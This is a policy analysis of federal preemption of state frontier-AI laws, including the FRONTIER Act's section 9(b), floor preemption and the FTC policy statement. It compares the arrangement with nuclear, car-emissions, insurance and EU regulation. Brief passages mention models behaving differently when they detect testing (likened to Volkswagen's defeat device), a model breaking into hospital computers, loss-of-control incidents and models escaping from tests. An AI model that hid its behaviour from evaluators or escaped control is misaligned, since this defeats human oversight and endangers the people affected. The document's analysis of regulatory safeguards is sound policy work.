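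The order binds federal agencies, but it doesn't cancel any state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, but the threat to withhold funding can still work if a governor would rather have the broadband money than an AI law. A state that lost its money could ask a court whether Congress had authorised the funding condition.

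The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, in the first big test of state power to regulate AI. An order blocked enforcement in April 2026, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on whether it was valid. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

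The lawsuits left no precedent that would help the administration against California or New York. But a lawsuit can lead legislators to give up much of a law even if no court rules against it. That may have happened in Colorado, although the state had already postponed its law before anyone sued.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, then voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The draft said that a law like the one Colorado had replaced seven weeks earlier was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

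EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Federal regulations can sometimes displace state law, but a policy statement only gives an agency's opinion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court declined to follow the Food and Drug Administration's view that federal drug labelling rules blocked lawsuits under state law. The FTC's theory is also weak when applied to the frontier laws, because a duty to publish an honest safety plan hardly conflicts with a federal ban on deception.

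| Action | Date | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | July 2025 | None; the Senate removed it from the bill |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | None directly; federal agencies can sue states or withhold some grants |
| White House framework for legislation | March 2026 | None; it is a request to Congress |
| Suits over Colorado's 2024 law | Spring 2026 | Paused enforcement, but no ruling on whether the law was valid |
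| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | None; it is a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | None unless Congress passes it |

### From the June draft to section 9(b)

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, explains that states would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens after a company deploys a model. This override of state law would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

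The draft's wording left it unclear whether the frontier laws would be preempted. SB 53 requires a developer to plan for risks during development and to publish a report when it releases a model, so a court might have had to decide separately whether each part of the law was preempted. DLA Piper wrote only that the wording "could" preempt the three states' laws. Trahan's office said the laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the national standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

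Critics saw little difference between federalising a law and blocking it. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court against other state measures (Broadband Breakfast). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". Roll Call also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI as saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

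The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the pair introduced in July, is more precise. Under section 9(b), a state may not adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- telling the public or officials about catastrophic risks
- outside audits of how developers manage those risks
- reporting safety incidents

The clause has no expiry date. It targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the word "new" gives the states a possible defence. California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new, because they took effect before the federal law. A developer could reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties, and that a ban on enforcing state laws must cover existing ones. Congress should define "new" before it passes the bill,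 since a court may give the text more weight than a sponsor's summary.

The bill could also stop states from regulating companies that have no federal duties. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duty to report incidents applies only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. If Michigan required a company to report that its smaller model had broken into a hospital's computers, section 9(b) would probably block the requirement, and nothing in the bill would make the company report the break-in to the federal government.

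The gap may be narrower for disclosure and audits. Those parts of section 9 deal with "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. A state could argue that it can still require safety plans for smaller models.

Some tougher state laws might survive more easily than mild ones. Section 9(b) covers rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports, so it doesn't clearly cover a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A developer challenging such a ban would have to argue that it conflicts with another part of the federal law, such as the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model. SB 53's whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside those three areas.

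States would keep their general consumer protection laws, their child protection laws, and their rules on what AI state agencies buy. So California could probably still bring a case like its suit over the Hugging Face hack, as long as it relied on laws that don't single out AI developers.

State attorneys general could also sue under the FRONTIER Act itself, but federal suits would take priority. If the US Attorney General sued a developer first, no state could sue it for the same violation while that case continued. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file a suit and settle it cheaply, though a judge might object to the settlement.

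### What a floor would save

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she also wants to expand incident reporting and add rules for AI systems that help build new models.

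The July version of the FRONTIER Act is already stricter than the state laws in several ways. It would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the states have not done.

The table shows what might happen to the state rules if Trahan kept the July bill's duties and courts decided that the word "new" didn't protect existing laws.

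| State rule | Under the July text | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | Displaced | Displaced, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadline | Displaced | Unclear: the deadline is the same, but the federal bill covers more incidents |
| New York's power to add reporting rules | Displaced | Survives where the added rules are more protective |
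| Illinois's yearly audit | Displaced | Survives at least for companies that federal audits don't cover |
| California's protection for whistleblowers | Probably survives | Survives |

A federal floor would therefore preserve less of the three current state laws than its supporters might expect, but it would do more to protect laws that states pass later. For example, California could require developers to report near misses, and New York could require access to unreleased models, without waiting for Congress to agree.

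Making the federal rules a floor would leave regulation less uniform, because a developer would have to follow them and any stricter state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the July bill as a national standard meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The loss of uniformity may be one reason Obernolte has not agreed to the change. But the state frontier laws are so alike that the extra burden would be small at first, and it would grow only if states began adding very different requirements.

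### Who decides which law is "more protective"

Some state and federal requirements are easy to compare. A 24-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one if everything else is the same. For other requirements, which law is more protective depends on the company. Illinois requires a yearly audit of a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue. The federal bill would not require one if that developer had spent only $700 million on AI in three years, because the bill's spending threshold is $1 billion. A young company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over those three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

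Penalties are also hard to compare. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal bill allows $1 million for each day a violation lasts. The federal penalty is lower for a one-day violation but higher for a week-long one, if Illinois counts the week as a single violation.

The hardest cases require technical judgement. Suppose New York required a detailed report within 24 hours of an incident. A developer could argue that the stricter rule made people less safe because its engineers would be writing the report when they should be containing the model. A judge would need to understand how such an incident unfolds to assess this argument.

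One open question about Trahan's outline, according to Broadband Breakfast, is who would decide whether a state law is blocked. If Congress left that decision to the courts, a developer could sue to block the law, and each side would hire experts. The judge would be independent of the White House, but the case could last years and different courts could disagree. A state without its own specialists would also start at a disadvantage.

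Congress could instead give the decision to a federal agency. It has done this for financial privacy, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can determine whether a state law gives consumers more protection than the federal one. For frontier AI, the obvious choice would be the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the FRONTIER Act would create. That office could ask CAISI's testers for help. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so in the present administration the job would go to someone working for a president who wants fewer state AI laws.

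The safest bill would probably leave fewer decisions to be made later. It could name the three existing laws as valid and list the kinds of state rule that always count as more protective, such as shorter deadlines, wider definitions of an incident and more frequent audits. Courts could decide the remaining cases, with CAISI's technical advice on the public record. A state rule should stay in force while a court considers it, because otherwise a company could suspend the rule by suing.

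### Displacing state law before the federal office is ready

Section 9 of the July bill has no delayed start, so it would presumably block state rules as soon as the president signed the bill, but the federal duties would begin later. If he signed it on 1 July 2027, the government would have until late December to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks and arrange their first yearly audits. For months, a developer could have no duty to report a serious incident unless it posed an imminent danger to life, in which case the developer would still have to report it to law enforcement.

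A lack of funding could make the gap much longer. The largest developers would have a year to hire a licensed auditor, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor able to take on the work. If Congress didn't fund the office and it never issued a licence, that year would never start, and section 9(b) would still bar the states from requiring such reviews.

The bill would require the Under Secretary to charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The fee would not pay for writing regulations, licensing auditors or reading incident reports. New York's levy is broader because it pays for running the state's programme. If a court struck down the programme's main duties, DIGIT could lose the levy along with its work.

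An unfunded federal law would be better than a bare moratorium because developers would still have to publish frameworks and undergo yearly audits, and state attorneys general could enforce those duties. But few of them employ anyone who can judge a biology test, and New York's specialist office might no longer exist to help them.

The exchange looks much better with proper funding. The country would lose some publishing and reporting duties under state law, but it would gain a wider duty to report incidents, minimum standards for safety plans and an official who could suspend a dangerous model. The June draft at least paired its block on state laws with more money for CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

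A federal floor protects against some of this risk. If the federal office never licensed an auditor, Illinois could keep its own audits and California could require stronger ones. But a stronger federal law would displace a weaker state law even if nobody in Washington enforced it. For example, an unenforced 72-hour federal deadline could replace California's 15-day deadline.

Congress could prevent a gap in enforcement by displacing each state duty only after the matching federal duty is in force and an office is open to enforce it. It could also let the state laws take effect again if the office's budget fell below a set amount. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, but they would have a good reason to lobby for the office's funding.

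### The votes in Congress

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says members of both parties support a compulsory risk-management framework for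 frontier developers, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them, whereas they would usually need only four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the threat of a veto as a reason to expect lighter rules.

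The veto is a particular problem for floor preemption. The White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, so Trump has little reason to sign a bill that leaves their strictest rules in place. A bill that blocked those rules would suit him better, but many Democrats objected to the June draft because it did that. Hendrix reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

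A compromise might combine a temporary block on state laws with guaranteed money for the federal office, or keep the three existing laws and limit new ones. Neither side had publicly offered such a deal by early December.

The new majorities don't need the president's signature to hold hearings, demand documents, or refuse to pass a budget that contains a moratorium on state laws. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staffing have affected its independence.

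The states may move faster than the federal government. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and took the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

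## How nuclear safety, car emissions, insurance and the EU divide the work

US states have regulated radioactive materials, car exhaust and insurance companies for decades, each under a different arrangement with the federal government. Their experience helps show whether a state can sustain expensive technical work. The European Union (EU) already divides AI regulation between its central institutions and its member states, but these are countries with national budgets and intelligence services, so they aren't equivalent to California or New York.

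### Why Congress has taken over from the states

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) finds that Congress usually had one of three aims when it displaced state laws on a new technology: to keep conflicting rules from splitting up a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the whole country, or to use expertise that the federal government was best placed to build.

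Nutrition labels are an example of conflicting rules. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labelling laws, and food manufacturers asked Congress for a single national law. Congress wrote strict rules and let the states enforce them but not change them.

Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food is the clearest case of a single state provoking Congress to override it. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. No other state had such a rule in force, but about half were considering one. Many people thought the labels would confuse shoppers, because experts broadly agreed that the food carried no extra risk. Vermont's law is a poor match for California's SB 53, because two other states have copied most of SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to make it stricter.

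Expertise is a better reason for Congress to act on frontier AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to nuclear power and new drugs, where most state agencies lack the scale and technical staff to do the federal regulators' work. In 2025 they thought the development of AI models was the strongest case for federal regulation, partly because federal agencies would attract testers more easily than states would. They also warn that a single regulator can hold up a whole industry, as critics say the nuclear and drug regulators have done.

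Congress has rarely taken over an entire subject, and it has typically replaced state rules with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for it to act is after state laws start to conflict but before state policies are deeply entrenched. By that standard, Congress has little reason to hurry, because the three frontier laws hardly conflict.

### Reactors for Washington, radioactive materials for the states

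The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses commercial reactors and keeps two inspectors at each plant. States regulate most other radioactive material, such as the sources hospitals use to treat cancer and the devices engineers use to find cracks in welds. Under agreements with the NRC, 40 states oversee about 16,000 licences for this material, roughly 90% of the national total and an average of 400 per state.

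To become an Agreement State, a state needs its own legal powers and a programme that the NRC finds adequate to protect public health and compatible with federal rules. According to the NRC's *Agreement States*, the agency then publishes the proposed agreement for public comment, its chairman and the state's governor sign the final version, and the state takes over the licences.

The NRC remains responsible for checking the state's work under Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, according to NRC's *National Materials Program*. It does so about every four or five years, with reviewers from its own staff and from other states. The Organization of Agreement States counted ten reviews in one year, for which 12 states supplied 19 team members. A board that includes a state representative considers the findings, and its chair makes the final decision. In March 2026 the NRC introduced criteria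 for giving selected programmes more time between reviews (*Agreement State Communications for 2026*).

The NRC also helps states find qualified people. It runs technical courses for state inspectors and licence reviewers, employs some state staff as instructors and pays some of the travel costs. Federal and state officials develop new regulations and guidance together.

Companies and hospitals fund much of the oversight through licence fees. The NRC recovered most of its fiscal 2025 budget of about $944 million this way, and Agreement States generally charge their own fees. The states can run much smaller offices than the NRC because checking how a hospital stores its radioactive sources doesn't require a reactor engineer.

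The NRC can identify a weak state programme through these reviews. In 2013 it put Georgia's on probation, which it lifted after the state made improvements. A state can also return the work to the NRC, as Idaho did in 1991. In both cases a federal agency with its own specialists could step in.

The states succeed partly because they don't duplicate each other's work. Hospitals in Ohio and Texas keep different radioactive sources, so each of the 40 state offices has its own material to oversee. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, would all be examining the same few AI developers. A frontier model is more like a reactor design, which takes rare expertise to judge and which one agency can assess for every state that might host a plant.

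Federal review of state programmes would be easier to copy. CAISI could train New York's framework reviewers, and a team of federal and state experts could check their work every few years. But the NRC can supervise 40 states because it has a large technical staff. CAISI has about $10 million a year, so it would have to do much less of its own testing if it took on that role.

### California's car laboratory

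California began limiting car exhaust in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers argued that California was a special case and that other states did not need to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the companies asked for national ones instead. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, but let California apply for a waiver.

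Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. A federal appeals court, quoted in Midpage's *Daimler Truck North America LLC*, described the result as a compromise that left manufacturers with two standards, rather than the one they wanted or the 51 they feared.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether to grant the waivers. It must by law grant one unless it finds a specific fault, for example that California doesn't need its own standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The EPA has granted more than 100, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

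The California Air Resources Board (CARB) writes the standards and tests vehicles in its own laboratory. It has well over 1,500 employees, who also work on other kinds of air pollution. In 2021 it opened a $419 million testing centre in Riverside. Most of CARB's money comes from fees on vehicles and charges on polluters, so it depends less on general taxes than many state agencies do.

Other states benefit from this work without building their own laboratories. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that 18 other states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's rules. States that use the rules accounted for 40% of new car sales in 2022, and many manufacturers have been willing to make all their cars comply.

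The Volkswagen case showed the skill of CARB's engineers, although CARB's standard test had missed the cheating. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on Californian roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, though the same cars had passed CARB's laboratory test on rollers.

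CARB began investigating in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. CARB's engineers then tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. CARB and the EPA told the company they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to the deception. CARB later put about $154 million from the case towards the Riverside laboratory.

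The outside researchers found the problem, but CARB could repeat and vary the tests until the company ran out of excuses, and it could help keep the company's new cars off the market. No state has either ability for frontier AI. AI also needs varied tests, because a model, like the cars, may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

Cars also resemble frontier models in that a few companies sell much the same product everywhere and a testing laboratory is a large fixed cost. But CARB can take a car off the street and test it without asking the manufacturer, whereas an AI tester needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased model. CARB also compares its readings with a legal limit in grams per mile, and there is no such number for the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen. Finally, smog was a local problem, which gave Californians a strong reason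 to pay for the work themselves.

### The fight over California's waivers

After more than half a century of regulating car emissions, California has the money and engineers to continue, but it may lose the legal permission to set its own standards. In 2025 the EPA sent Congress three of the state's waivers, including the one for its plan to require all new passenger vehicles to be zero-emission by 2035, and Congress voted to cancel all three. California and ten other states sued the day President Trump signed the resolutions, according to Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*. The court had not decided the case by early September 2026.

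In June 2026 the EPA reclassified four older waivers as "rules" so that Congress could cancel them as well. The waivers cover standards including California's greenhouse gas standards from 2008 and its car standards from 2012, according to the California Attorney General (2026). California sued again, and in early September Judge Beryl Howell temporarily blocked the reclassification, which she called "gamesmanship".

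The administration has asked a federal appeals court to lift the judge's order (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups backed the appeal in November (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). For now, California aims to keep enforcing its earlier standards.

The dispute shows the risk of copying the waiver for frontier AI. A state would need federal approval for each new rule, and an administration that disliked the rule could refuse approval or try to withdraw it later. The floor that Representative Trahan has outlined would be safer for the states because they could pass stricter laws without asking first, although Congress could repeal the floor too.

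### The insurance regulators' shared office

A federal law from 1945 leaves most insurance regulation to the states. They pool much of the technical work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. For 2026 the NAIC (2025) budgeted for $186.3 million in expenses and 576 staff. Almost half work on information technology, and about 170 on financial and market regulation.

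States contribute only $2.6 million, or about 1.5% of the association's operating revenue. Each state's share depends on the premiums that insurers based there collect. California, Florida, New York and Texas pay the maximum of $150,000, while Wyoming pays the minimum of $10,000.

Insurers provide far more of the NAIC's revenue. They pay a combined $51.6 million to file their accounts, at $30 per million dollars of premiums, up to a cap. The NAIC expects to earn another $36.3 million by valuing investments, mostly for insurers. Together these make up about half its operating revenue. The rest comes mainly from licensing services, other filings and data sales.

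An insurer files its accounts with the NAIC once instead of sending them separately to every state where it does business. Regulators can usually read them within 24 hours. The NAIC also supplies software for detecting signs of financial trouble and trains state staff. According to the NAIC, many of its systems would cost too much for a single state to build.

Each state still makes its own regulatory and enforcement decisions (NAIC's *Budget*). But sharing experts can gradually shift influence towards whoever employs them. NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, warned that growing national expertise could blur the line between supporting regulators and doing their job. The NAIC replied that it aims to support state regulation, not replace it (NAIC's *Summary of Comments Proposed 2026 Budget*).

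The association is good evidence that states can jointly pay for a large technical body. It spends more than 18 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, and its budget is nearly twice the $100 million a year that a thorough frontier laboratory might cost. It also spares each state from hiring the same specialists.

Collecting the money would be harder in frontier AI. The NAIC's figures imply that about 4,600 insurers filed accounts in 2025, paying an average of roughly $11,000 each. To raise the same $50 million, eight AI developers would have to pay more than $6 million each. A shared AI laboratory would therefore depend heavily on every developer's payment, whereas the NAIC can lose an insurer with little effect on its income.

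Insurance regulators also have more power over insurers than states have over AI developers. An insurer needs a state's permission to sell policies there and must open its books to examiners. No state requires a licence to offer a frontier model. An AI version of the NAIC would therefore need a law giving it access to records and models before its experts could do much.

### What the states missed at AIG

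American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, nearly collapsed in September 2008. The federal government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

Much of the damage came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments. The subsidiary wasn't an insurance company, so the state regulators didn't supervise it. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for supervising the whole AIG group but failed to act in time.

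But the states did supervise AIG's life insurers, which also took enormous risks. The insurers lent bonds to other firms in exchange for cash, and AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. When the housing market fell, the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back. AIG could not sell the securities without heavy losses. The lending programme lost about $21 billion in 2008, and federal money kept the life insurers going.

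Shared analysis worked poorly here. The NAIC had accounts from all the life insurers, but the accounting rules let the insurers leave much of the lending programme off their balance sheets. AIG also ran the programme centrally, while regulators in several states each oversaw a few of the companies. State officials noticed the danger before the crisis and got AIG to start shrinking the programme, but it was still far too large when the borrowers wanted their money back.

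The NAIC later tightened the reporting rules and relied less on credit ratings to judge mortgage securities. It now sells insurers valuations based on financial models. The 2026 price is $85 for each security backed by home loans. The shared office could therefore correct its methods for every state at once, but it did so only after a disaster.

The AIG case doesn't support leaving all oversight to the federal government either. The federal supervisor could see the whole company, which no state could, but it did no better than the states. Congress abolished that agency after the crisis.

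State AI offices could repeat the insurance regulators' mistake if each read only the filings OpenAI sent it and nobody compared them. They might all miss a pattern of models escaping from tests. Pooling the filings would help only if states also required developers to report the escapes. AI laws mostly don't require this now, just as the old accounting rules left out much of AIG's lending.

### Europe's 36-person evaluation unit

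The EU's AI Act regulates frontier models centrally. The European Commission's AI Office has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities enforce the rules on most uses of AI, such as a bank's credit-scoring system or a company's hiring software.

The AI Office also oversees some products. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office is responsible for a system when the same company built both the system and the underlying model. The office also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer such as OpenAI therefore doesn't have to deal with 27 national authorities over its own chatbot.

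Germany has about twice as many people as California, and France has nuclear weapons and specialists who work on them. Both could probably afford a laboratory to test frontier models more easily than any US state could. They still agreed to have the EU do the testing, which gives some support to the view that one regulator should test models for everyone. The EU pays for the AI Office from its general budget, while each country pays for its own authorities.

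The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation.

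The AI Office's staff is small relative to its powers. The 36 people in Stan's headline work in the unit that evaluates models, and the office as a whole is larger. NIST wants to add almost as many posts to CAISI in a single year. With a team this size, the AI Office will probably have to examine only a few models closely and rely on outside experts or the developers' own tests for the rest.

The Commission started using the powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, whereas Mondaq gives 29 August. In one group of requests, the Commission asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It hasn't named these developers. It sent another group of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries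 of their training data.

A company can face a fine for a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

### Sixteen late governments

The EU system is weaker at the national level. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). More than a year later, 16 of the 27 had still not finished, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that cites Politico. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had designated no authority, and ten others had made only provisional choices.

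Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the countries that are late. Experts want to go further and create a European digital agency, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

Some governments are trying to save money and time by using existing regulators. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found in April that nine countries, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Most of the countries it surveyed planned to divide the work among several authorities. A telecoms regulator has engineers and lawyers who are used to dealing with large companies, but it may know little about AI in hiring or medicine.

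The delays have done less harm than they might have, because the EU also postponed many of the duties these authorities will enforce. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives December 2027 as the new start date for duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring and employment. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

Some of the work is needed sooner. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If a small company in a country with no such authority built one of these apps on someone else's model, the app would normally fall outside the AI Office's remit, and a victim might have nobody to complain to.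 The victim could still go to court, but that is slower and more expensive than filing a complaint.

Europe's experience shows that a deadline in a central law won't make 27 governments build capable offices on time. American states are in a somewhat better position, because only the ones that want to regulate frontier AI have to set up an office. No EU member state has been given the job of overseeing frontier models, so Europe's experience can't show whether a smaller government could do it.

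### What the successful programmes have in common

In three American programmes, states have done demanding technical work for decades. The programmes share several conditions that state oversight of frontier AI mostly lacks.

| Condition | Radioactive materials | Car emissions | Insurance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States don't repeat each other's work | Each state has its own licence holders | One state runs the laboratory and others adopt its rules | States share data systems and specialists | No; three states cover the same developers |
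| Steady money from outside the general budget | Licence fees | Vehicle fees and charges on polluters | Insurers' fees | Partly; New York charges developers |
| Power to inspect or test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No routine power over unreleased models |
| Experts beyond the state's own staff | NRC training and reviews | EPA laboratory | NAIC | Informal help only |
| A role protected by federal law | Yes | Yes, but under attack | Yes | No |

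States could avoid repeating each other's work by assigning each developer a lead state. Insurance regulators already do something like this for large groups of companies. New York might review OpenAI's safety framework while California reviewed Anthropic's, and each would share its findings with the other states. The states would still need a common laboratory to test the models.

Oversight could also be divided by topic between the states and Washington, as David Beier, a member of a California state oversight commission, proposes in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*. He would put the federal government in charge of national security, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. States would keep control of local matters such as the electricity and water that data centres use, which their utility commissions have handled for decades.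 Beier supports SB 53 as a temporary measure until Congress passes a similar law.

His division fits the record of these programmes well. For example, the NRC regulates nuclear reactors, while states regulate hospitals' use of radioactive materials. But his division would leave states with little permanent role in overseeing frontier developers, and it depends on Congress actually replacing state laws with federal ones.

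Money is the easiest condition to meet, since other states could copy New York's levy. Access is harder to secure. CARB, the NRC and the insurance regulators can all stop a company from doing business if it won't cooperate, and their experts would achieve much less without that power. A state could require developers to provide access to unreleased models before selling them in the state, but a developer would probably challenge the law in court.

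States can pass their own laws to share a laboratory, charge developers for it and demand access to models. They can't make CAISI train their staff or lend them its testers, and Congress could still override the state laws after the laboratory opens.
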